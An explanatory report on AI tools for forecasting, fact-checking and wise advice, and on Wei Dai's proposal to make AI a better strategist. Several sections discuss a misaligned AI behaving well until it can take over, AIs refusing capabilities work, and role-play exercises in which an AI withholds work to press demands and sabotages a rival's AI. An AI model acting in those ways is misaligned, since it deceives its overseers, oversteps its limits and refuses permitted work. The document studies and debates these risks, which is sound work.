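AI forecasting already works well on short-term questions, and AI now writes about half of the fact-checking notes that appear on the social network X. Most other tools for improving AI's judgement or helping people decide what to believe are still designs or early prototypes. The published results measure forecasts and fact-checks, not whether leaders made better decisions.

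### From essays to prototypes

The field is small and recent. Finnveden published a list of project ideas in January 2024 and set priorities among them that August in the essay for Forethought. The essay also points to earlier work by Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. A related goal is to build "AI intellectuals", which would do the broad strategic analysis that people now get from consultants, think tanks and commentators. Supporters expect the first ones to be mediocre and to earn trust gradually.

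In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (April 2024), Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, offered $25,000 in prizes. They reasoned that advanced AI will create many new situations, and that people choose better when they have wise advice. The contest drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, suggested using AI simulations to avoid large strategic errors, but thought AI would struggle to correct a wrong paradigm.

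Another winner, Chris Leong, compared four ways to produce a wise AI adviser. A developer could train it to imitate people considered wise, reward it according to human demonstrations and feedback, or work out the principles of wisdom and build the adviser on them. The fourth and crudest option is to show decision-makers a large assortment of wise principles and anecdotes and hope some help. Leong favoured imitation, but one judge found the comparison more valuable than the case for imitation. Imitation requires somebody to choose whom to imitate, and people who disagree about strategy will also disagree about who is wise.

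The Future of Life Foundation has provided some of the money for prototypes. Its 12-week *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* in 2025 offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 to people working on pilot tools. Someone apparently from the foundation replied on Forethought's newsletter that several of the projects had continued and that the foundation was undecided about further fellowships. Forethought has published a series of tool designs, collected in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026).

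### Which projects are worth doing?

Finnveden's two tests are that general AI progress shouldn't make a project obsolete and that industry shouldn't already have strong reasons to do it.

The first test is based on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods that use more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human know-how. A program that takes a model through an expert's fixed list of forecasting steps may help today, but Finnveden expects future systems to move between such steps without a script. A more durable project is to have one AI write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second answer them, and a third grade the answers the next day. This method produces more training data when given more computing power.

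Teaching AI agents to use websites made for people fails the second test because companies already want agents that can do this. Companies have less reason to study which kinds of argument lead people to the truth on questions that are hard to verify, so that research passes.

Finnveden's plan for long-range forecasting shows how such projects could fit together. Developers can generate enough questions about the next few days to train a model's intuition directly. They will have fewer examples for questions about the next 1 to 12 months, but enough to learn which styles of reasoning tend to work. Beyond a year they will have to rely on human feedback, and they can use the medium-range results to decide what feedback to give. For example, if arguments from analogy do badly on six-month questions, raters should distrust them on ten-year ones. Finnveden also proposes that a team make an AI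 adviser as subtly misleading as possible on medium-range questions, to see whether the people it advises notice.

The plan depends on reasoning that works over six months also working over ten years, and the transition could make that untrue. Still, it would give raters some evidence about which arguments to reward, since they now have little to go on beyond their own impressions.

Work that fails the tests can still have some value. People who build a tool that lasts a year may learn skills they can use on the next one, or the tool may persuade a government to start preparing.

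The main projects fall into four groups. "Epistemic virtue" in the table means good habits in handling the truth, such as admitting doubt and not flattering the user.

| Project | What goes in | What comes out | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic awareness | A question or plan, with background information | Probabilities, possible futures, explanations of rivals' actions | Forecast scores, and indirect checks on long-range scenarios |
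| Collective understanding | Public claims and their sources | Notes, track records, a trail back to the evidence | Accuracy, and approval from readers who usually disagree |
| Tests of epistemic virtue | Matched or tricky questions put to a model | Scores for calibration, bias, flattery and clarity | Whether people who use high-scoring models form truer beliefs |
| Training for metacognition | Messy problems and examples of good reasoning | A model that notices when its approach doesn't fit | Ratings of the reasoning as well as the answer |

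### Forecasts and scenarios on request

Suppose the head of government asks whether the pause in AI training will hold. The AI forecasting tool described in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) would first turn this into several questions whose answers could be checked later, such as whether any company trains a model above a certain size and whether AI research slows down. It would then look up similar cases, estimate a probability for each question, and explain how the questions might differ from what the user meant. The forecast could show that the pause might technically hold while research speeds up.

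Forethought acknowledges that current models often fail to detect when a question is out of distribution, and that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions. The design therefore includes a warning when the tool's record on similar questions is weak.

A second tool would explore what might happen if the government withdrew from a treaty. AI would play the main actors, and another AI, the "game master", would judge the effects of their decisions. After hundreds of runs, the user would see the common outcomes and the moments when small changes mattered most.

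Researchers have already built something similar in the war simulations described earlier. Those experiments reveal a weakness, because Payne's rules rewarded forceful moves in every game, and a biased game master would likewise affect every run. If 400 of 500 runs ended with the rival starting a crash programme, the head of government would learn what the game master usually decides, but could not conclude that the real chance is 80%. Developers can replay historical crises or check the parts of a scenario that come true early, though Forethought admits that neither fully solves the problem. The tool could still show a leader possibilities they had missed.

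Forethought's third design would analyse open-source intelligence, meaning information that anyone can obtain legally. If the rival bought land next to a power station, the tool might list three explanations with the evidence for each. This would be better than a memo that gave only the alarming explanation, but public evidence may not show which is correct. Rivals who expect such analysis will also choose more carefully what to reveal.

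### AI notes that people check

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has the best evidence that it works of any tool for collective understanding. Contributors write short notes on posts that may mislead, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note widely only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X began letting AI write notes in September 2025, but people still rate them.

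The developer who blogs as nathanpmyoung built an early AI writer of Community Notes with support from the Future of Life Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. *World's First AI Community Note* describes how the program searches the web, drafts a note, checks that the linked page supports it, and discards notes on jokes or trivial errors. One of its notes was the first AI-written note to be approved, and its notes together had more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

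The developer nevertheless called the program mediocre because it kept declaring that events hadn't happened after seeing only a few search results. To fix this, the developer told it to report only what a source says. When a rumour spread that Trump had died, for example, a good note would have said that he was seen golfing on a certain date, not that the rumour was false. An AI adviser could make the same mistake if it found no sign of a secret data centre in intelligence files and reported that there wasn't one.

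*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes that raters found helpful in June 2026 and used 22% of all ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as other writers did on average. The team works for the company that owns X, but its figures are consistent with an outside count by Indicator, which found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May.

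In an independent field test, raters preferred AI notes to human ones. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher among politically moderate raters, but the advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right.

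Only 13% of the AI notes appeared publicly, against 18% of the human notes, but the comparison is unfair to the AI notes. X gave AI writers access to posts only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and attracted fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again scored higher.

These results are weaker evidence about strategic advice, because the AI writer's advantage was largest on subjects such as health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist. No such source can settle whether a rival will keep a treaty. Raters' approval is also an imperfect measure of truth, since people who disagree about politics can share a mistake. Even notes that raters never approve can mislead people. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly dated a video of a Boston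 protest to 2017. A screenshot of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim.

### Track records and trails of evidence

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a system in which AI collects a person's past statements, sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and scores each kind separately. A ministry official could then see, for example, that an analyst is usually right about trade but exaggerates military threats. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and notes that early prototypes exist.

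The main danger is that people would adapt to the scores. An analyst could improve their record by predicting only what is nearly certain or by deleting old mistakes. Forethought suggests also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes things.

The other design traces claims to their origins. AI would divide a document into separate claims, follow each one through its citations, and mark weak or circular sources. With this tool, commanders in the Chinese ship case could have seen that the report of nuclear components came from a chatbot's reading of a manifest. It could also show that ten reassuring safety studies all depend on the same theory.

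Errors can accumulate along the trail. If AI traces each link correctly 97% of the time, it will get all of an eight-link chain right only about 78% of the time. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building the full system, but expects it to be useful mainly at a large scale, which makes it hard to start. A single ministry could begin with its own reports, since it already holds most of their sources.

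### Testing models for epistemic virtue

Forethought proposes public tests with regular rankings to help users choose trustworthy models. In a "flip test", the examiner describes the same dispute twice, swapping which side is the model's developer. Suppose a model supports a position in 62% of cases when its developer holds it and in 48% when a competitor does. The 14-point difference would suggest that the model favours its developer, even if the examiner doesn't know which side is right. Examiners can test for flattery by swapping the user's opinion instead.

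Another test targets statements that are accurate but misleading. An AI would list every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer, then check each one against the sources. If a memo said "The rival has signed the treaty but continues to build data centres", many readers would conclude that the rival was cheating. A treaty that limits training may allow new data centres, so the memo would lose points for implying a violation.

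Researchers have already built tests for some of the qualities a good adviser needs. ConfidenceBench scores calibration, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery across dozens of models. Finnveden suggests a more direct test of whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. This would identify an adviser that scores well on every individual quality but still leaves its users misinformed. However, the examiners need to know the right answers, so they would have to test strategy through short-term forecasts or historical cases.

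### Teaching a model to monitor its reasoning

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI's weakest point is metacognition, the monitoring of its own thinking. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the goals conflict or the situation is unprecedented. People approach such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal analysis, but these often lead to conflicting answers. Metacognition helps people seek missing information, choose between approaches and check whether the result makes sense.

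In one of their examples, a leading heart specialist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history. An AI adviser with the same skill might notice that it has no inspection data on the rival and ask for some before giving a figure of 90%.

Ordinary training rewards a model's output, so it can reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model to state its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 practice cases correctly, but in 20 of those it guessed when it should have asked for more information. Ordinary training would reward all 60 answers, but their method would reward only the other 40.

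However, a model may not report the strategy it actually used. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that models invent explanations of their own reasoning, so this training might only teach a model to name the right strategy without using it. They also list changes to a model's design, including checkpoints where it stops to reconsider if its confidence is too low. But a model as overconfident as GPT-5.6-sol was in Sánchez's test would rarely be unsure enough to stop.

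One proposal for measuring progress toward wiser AI is to adapt tests of wise reasoning in people. A model would read a detailed dilemma and reflect on what to do next, and human raters would score its reasoning against criteria chosen in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their ratings matched the human ones. The dilemmas should be new, so that the model can't recall published answers, and some should concern choices an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

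The article is a research proposal, and Johnson and colleagues do not report training or testing any model this way. Existing tests of metacognition mostly measure calibration, which is much easier to score but covers only part of what the researchers mean by wisdom.

### If AI can build the tools

Most of these tools may soon be easy to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the main obstacle used to be weak models, and is now that few people have worked on the tools. As AI takes over research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. The remaining problems will be paying for that computing power, getting people to trust the right tools, and finding out whether a tool is correct on questions that are hard to check.

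Community Notes has already gone through a small version of this change. AI can write as many notes as X will accept, but people have limited time to rate them. Of the notes without a verdict, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum a note needs to be shown. X therefore limits how many notes each AI writer can post based on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters judge helpful minus the share they judge unhelpful. An AI writer with a 10% hit rate can post 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate can post 500. Human writers have an average hit rate of about 1.4%.

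Strategy has no comparable crowd of raters who can settle a question within hours. Forethought worries that a powerful tool could therefore steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. It considers this risk small in forecasting, where people can eventually check predictions against outcomes, and large in conceptual research, where they may mistake a satisfying explanation for a correct one.

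Forethought's argument makes Finnveden's first test harder to pass. A forecasting app that a small team builds by hand may be obsolete once AI can produce a better one from a description. Work that depends on human time is more likely to pass. For example, an organisation could start recording how its researchers discuss hard problems, or collecting experienced officials' judgements about which past decisions were wise. Even a very capable AI couldn't recover a discussion that nobody recorded. Finnveden's proposals to generate forecasting questions and to date old text accurately also pass, because future AI could use the results.

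Testing also becomes more valuable than building. Forethought suggests that organisations with little money but good incentives could evaluate the tools that richer companies make. Such evaluation is useful for X's AI writer, for example, because one company owns the platform, the writer and the Grok models behind it. Outsiders can check the results because X publishes the ratings and the scoring program.

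Releasing a tool early may still matter, because people tend to keep using a tool they trust, even a mediocre one. Forethought argues that some tool will be first in any case, so careful builders shouldn't leave being first to others. That is a good reason for builders to release a tool early, but not for a ministry to commit to the first one that works.

### Would leaders use better tools?

Good forecasting methods have existed for years, but most governments and companies still don't use them much. Bad decisions also often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, when someone has already recommended a better course, and more accurate advice wouldn't help in those cases.

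Finnveden expects AI forecasting to spread more easily than human forecasting did. Forecasting techniques alone never gave outsiders enough of an advantage to beat experienced professionals, and professions change their habits slowly. AI developers already score their models numerically, and AI will eventually have many other advantages over human experts, so organisations that ignore it will fall behind. Companies and hedge funds feel that pressure much more than a president, who can make poor forecasts for years without losing office.

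However, leaders such as Kristersson and Trump have started using chatbots without any campaign to persuade them. If ordinary chatbots gained better judgement, leaders would therefore benefit automatically, while a separate forecasting system would need someone inside the government to risk their reputation by recommending it. This favours public tests that push developers to improve their main models, even if specialised tools give better answers.

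Agreeing on a method early could also reduce resistance. Finnveden points out that people may support a method more readily before they know its conclusions, because they expect it to confirm their views. A government and its opposition could agree on a forecasting system, and on how to score it, before anyone asks it about the treaty. The losing side could still reject the answer, but it would have to explain why it had approved the method.

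### Would tests reward the appearance of wisdom?

A model trained to score well on a wisdom test might learn only to sound wise. Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. The philosopher David Manley, a judge in the essay competition, questioned whether anyone should want systems whose seemingly deep insights people trust without being able to follow the reasoning. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, another entry, considers attaching a language model to the Go-playing program AlphaGo so that it could discuss its moves. The author guesses that it would be very hard to get anything more useful than justifications made up afterwards.

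Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers can't train models to suit one format. This helps against memorised tricks, but a model could learn a humble tone that impresses raters whatever the format.

A better check is whether the model is wrong more often when it warns that it may be wrong. Suppose a model gives this warning in 40% of its answers, and 18% of all its answers are wrong. If it is wrong in 30% of the answers with the warning and 10% of those without, the warning helps users judge which answers to trust. If it is wrong in 18% of both, the warning is uninformative. Examiners can run this check only on questions with known answers, so a model could pass it and still give uninformative warnings about a treaty. But if a model fails the check, a ministry has good reason to ignore its warnings on questions that can't be checked.

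## Would strategically abler AI make the transition safer?

AI that is better at strategy could make the transition to advanced AI safer if it shares its users' aims and they act on its advice. If it has other aims, the same skill would make it more dangerous. Wei Dai acknowledges both possibilities in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026). Dai still thinks some people could reasonably work on making AI a better strategist, because such an AI might help bring about a pause in AI development.

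### How the proposal works

Dai wants to avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which does the same in turn, with people doing less of the work each time. The proposal starts with AI that is roughly as capable as people and roughly aligned, so it tries to help them. Researchers improve its strategic competence, meaning its skill at choosing good high-level courses of action when other actors have their own aims. The AI then realises that recursive self-improvement is too dangerous, because it isn't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to make the process go well. It convinces people of this, or helps those who already agree, and they set up a pause.

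In the earlier example, the head of an AI company asked whether AI agents could safely keep building their own successor, and the adviser sincerely but wrongly said yes. Dai hopes that a better strategist would say no. It could then help the company work out what terms a rival would accept and how each could check on the other.

Dai previously planned to improve AI's philosophical competence so that it could guide people through the transition, but now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy has some of the same problems, since feedback is scarce and developers have to rely on human judges. But people have a clearer idea of what success in strategy means. A good strategy gets an actor more of what it wants, given how others respond, while philosophers don't agree on what counts as success in philosophy.

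Strategy also has easier levels that a model can learn first, such as planning a software project, then a contract negotiation, then a company's entry into a new market. AI companies will probably train these lower levels anyway, because customers want agents that complete tasks. Dai is more concerned with the highest level, which includes questions like whether a country should race at all. Companies have less reason to work on that level.

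Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, provides some evidence on the lower levels. The company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another model, which could see how the work turned out, rated the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

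This kind of judgement seems to be improving, but researchers usually learn soon afterwards whether such choices were good. Skill at lower levels might not carry over to the highest one. GPT-5.2 won most of its games with deadlines in Payne's nuclear tournament by escalating, and a model that excels at winning such contests may still be poor at judging which ones to avoid.

### Advisers that rivals can both trust

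Dai's adviser could convince one leader and still not bring about a pause, which needs several parties. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber tries to solve this with advisers that many people trust. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth. They must also share enough of those methods that one adviser, or its user, can trust another's reasoning. If AI self-improvement is dangerous, Goldhaber expects that such advisers would warn everyone and that people could then coordinate their response.

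Goldhaber imagines this happening in two ways. In one, members of the public learn from their own AI advisers that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled AI race. They also realise that everyone else is hearing the same thing, so people who had kept quiet speak up and a large majority demands a halt. In the other, governments consult AI advisers that explain what each side knows and how it would respond to a threat. The advisers also suggest hardware and institutions that would let each side verify that the other is complying.

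The race model described earlier shows why both sides need to hear the warning. With winning worth 1 and doom worth −9, a government that puts the chance of doom at 20% would pause if its rival did, while one that puts it at 5% would build anyway. Suppose the correct figure is 20%, but one government's adviser says 20% and the other's says 5%. The second government builds. The first then builds too, even though its adviser was right, because pausing alone is worth −2.6 and building is worth −1.8. If both advisers had said 20%, and each government had known what the other was told, both could have paused.

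Disagreement between advisers could therefore lead to an ordinary race even when both sides want to stop. It could also leave the most cautious developers behind if they stop and the others don't. But agreement can be dangerous too, because if both advisers wrongly said 5%, both governments would race with more confidence. Goldhaber therefore wants reasoning that others can check, as well as advisers that agree.

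Goldhaber also warns against building advisers to recommend a particular policy. If a developer trained a model to recommend a pause, other governments would have no reason to treat that advice as a finding. Researchers who follow Dai's proposal would have the same problem if they measured success by how often their model recommended a pause.

In a comment on Dai's post, Goldhaber expects strategic competence to improve largely as models become more capable in general. Shared trust would need deliberate work on auditing and institutions, which Goldhaber doubts will happen by default. Every company will say that its own adviser deserves trust, and establishing which ones do may take so long that companies build more powerful AI first.

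### What if the AI isn't aligned?

Dai warns that the proposal could backfire if near-human AI is misaligned, because better strategy would make it easier for the AI to take over. Suppose, with invented figures, that greater strategic competence lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if the AI is aligned and raises it by 30 points if it isn't. Improving its strategy then reduces the overall danger only if the chance that it is aligned is above

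30 / (10 + 30) = 75%.

Developers would also find it harder to estimate that chance as the AI got better at strategy. A misaligned AI that is good at strategy is more likely to see that it should behave well until it has an opportunity to win, so a clean test record becomes weaker evidence of alignment. Dai's proposal therefore makes most sense if researchers have good evidence of alignment that doesn't depend on the AI's behaviour alone.

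### Would anyone listen to the warning?

A company could train its AI to stop warning about the risks of building more powerful AI. One commenter on Dai's post feared that this would work and leave developers with models that sincerely underestimate those risks. Such a model could still give excellent strategic advice on every other subject. Nobody has shown that a company has done this, but no company has yet had to choose between its business and a model that repeatedly advises it to stop development.

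A commenter on a related post found it hard to imagine companies listening even to an honest warning from an AI. People might struggle to follow the best arguments, and researchers would badly want to continue. Their managers might also press them to train the AI to stop objecting. The researchers would then have to ignore a real danger or quietly resist their own company.

At least one company, Anthropic, has publicly allowed that an AI might warn against continuing development. It writes that future models might be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they couldn't solve alignment. It also describes the opposite possibility, in which small flaws grow as models build their successors until people lose control. The statement doesn't commit Anthropic to following a model's advice to halt, though having published it, the company would find it more embarrassing to train its models not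 to give such advice.

Even a sincere, unaltered adviser might conclude that self-improvement is safe and see little reason for a pause. One commenter guessed that the first AI as good at research as a top human would find ways to become much more capable without losing its values. It would have access to its own code and to the process that trained it, and it could start simply by writing itself new lessons.

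An AI could correctly conclude that going ahead is safe for itself, even if it isn't safe for people. If an AI keeps the same values through ten upgrades, it has succeeded by its own standards, but people benefit only if those values were good to begin with. A leader would therefore need to ask what the AI means by "safe". If the AI really has solved alignment, though, "go ahead" is the right advice, and Goldhaber accepts that wise advisers might not agree with a halt.

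### People already see the danger

The hardest objection for Dai is that leaders may not need the warning. A commenter pointed out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world. Another thought that better general reasoning, without much strategic skill, would be enough for an AI to recommend slowing down. But if the case for slowing down is that simple, leaders have probably heard it already.

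Events in 2026 support this objection. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that several heads of AI companies agreed in September that a coordinated slowdown was needed. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops so they could monitor each company's safety practices, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to doing so. Other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own.

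A pause would require much more than outside evaluators. Anthropic says leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but says that if only one company paused, the main effect would be to change which company leads.

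Dai's proposal can survive this objection if AI helps with coordination as well as warning. An AI adviser might find inspection terms that neither government's negotiators had thought of, or show a reluctant company that it would gain from an agreement. One commenter also thought that much of the rush comes from uncertainty about whether the danger is real. AI should become less uncertain about this as its reasoning improves, while human reasoning stays much the same. But strategic skill alone can't reveal a hidden data centre, and a better forecast won't stop a company that would rather take the risk than lose the race.

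### Tools for people instead of an AI strategist

Dai considers greater strategic competence in AI even more double-edged than greater philosophical competence. One alternative is to build tools that make groups of people better at strategy. A tool might show two governments which assumptions about a treaty they disagree on, or collect objections from officials before a minister speaks. Someone who discussed this with Dai suggested that deliberately aiming for such tools would reduce the trade-off, because developers would then build quite different things.

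AI that records arguments and tracks forecasts has the clearest advantage over AI that recommends strategies if the AI turns out to be misaligned. It doesn't need to be able to plan a campaign of its own, so it would have less strategic skill to misuse if it were hostile. People who use such tools also get more practice at making strategic judgements than they would if they received finished recommendations.

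But the more useful a tool is, the more strategic skill it may need. To predict how a rival would respond to 50 possible treaties, a model must understand the rival well, and the same understanding would help it manipulate them. Tools also help whoever has them, including a general planning a coup. Tools reduce Dai's problem most when they improve how people argue and check one another, and least when an AI does the strategic thinking behind a simple interface.

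### AI that refuses

Another alternative is for AI to refuse to work on making AI more capable, as David Manheim proposes in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. Manheim argues that a model that builds its successor isn't improving itself, because its developer will discard it once the successor is ready. Even a model that doesn't care about people has little to gain from an uncontrolled race. People could lose control without any AI gaining it, and fierce competition might then be as bad for AI systems as for humans.

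Dai objects that models may not be strategically competent enough to decide to refuse, just as many people keep working on more powerful AI. Dai also argues that a model that refuses its developer's instructions is misaligned in one sense, so companies could probably correct the refusal with ordinary safety methods. Manheim concedes that companies can keep trying until they get a model that cooperates. A commenter adds that methods designed to stop an untrusted AI from secretly doing poor work could also force a reluctant one to continue.

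Refusal can also turn into a bid for power. Commenters described exercises in which people role-played as governments, companies and AI systems. In one, misaligned AIs declined to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to control the result. In another, the American AI stopped helping its company until people it trusted took charge, and was willing to sabotage China's AI in the meantime. These exercises are weak evidence of what AI would do, because they show how people imagine it behaving. But the second illustrates that an AI with the power to withhold its work can use that power to make other demands.

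A user can reject an adviser's recommendation to pause, so Dai's approach is less threatening to human control but also easier to ignore.

### Slowing AI first

Dai's first choice is to pause AI without waiting for AI to recommend it, and to work on enhancing human intelligence. Strategic advice from AI is more of a fallback in case no pause happens. If people slow down first, they don't have to trust near-human AI, but they have to design a pause that works.

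*AI 2040: Plan A*, a different proposal with a similar name, shows how difficult that could be. It comes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project and imagines a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040 instead of within a few years, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power keep growing.

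Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that this growth in computing power would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Under the plan, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement about five times as fast, so it would be 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 and 625 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040. A process that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less in 2040.

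Each country would place nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, to deter cheating. Forethought doubts that either would carry out the threat, because by then doing so would destroy most of the physical economy on both sides. It is sympathetic to the plan overall but leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, though it is unsure which version is safer.

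A good AI strategist might help find such flaws before governments sign anything, so the two approaches can support each other. A modest slowdown would also give people time to learn whether they can trust the strategist. Waiting for the strategist before slowing down at all is riskier, because it might become skilled only once self-improvement is under way.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

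Dai and Goldhaber want AI to advise people, who would still decide. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about letting superintelligent AI make some decisions itself. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Mills cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company.

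Supporters of this view argue, by analogy with self-driving cars, that once AI is clearly better at preventing deaths, it becomes irrational or even unethical for people to insist on keeping control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often advocated human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rivals had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving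 force in society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Ball said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

On the day of the Axios report, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes even if it would be more efficient, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his view is mixed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), he also said that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models fully autonomously, but didn't say where to draw the line.

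Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

The executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests, since Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose handing society over to AI. The harder question is which decisions count as tasks. Mills noted that Amodei had told The New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety are at stake. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them worse. Ordering a lockdown during an epidemic is both a life-critical decision and an act of government, so his distinction doesn't settle who should make it.

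Some people openly defend handing control to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and how most of humanity would consent.

An AI adviser can also end up making decisions without anyone formally handing them over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition will push decision-makers at every level to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. A minister who signs every AI recommendation without reading it still has the legal authority to refuse, but the AI is in effect making the decisions.

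Even a plan to slow AI down could let AI make decisions rather than only advise on them. The US–China deal would be enforced by threats, and Forethought suggests one possible way to strengthen them: programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody would be able to stop a false alarm as Petrov did in 1983.
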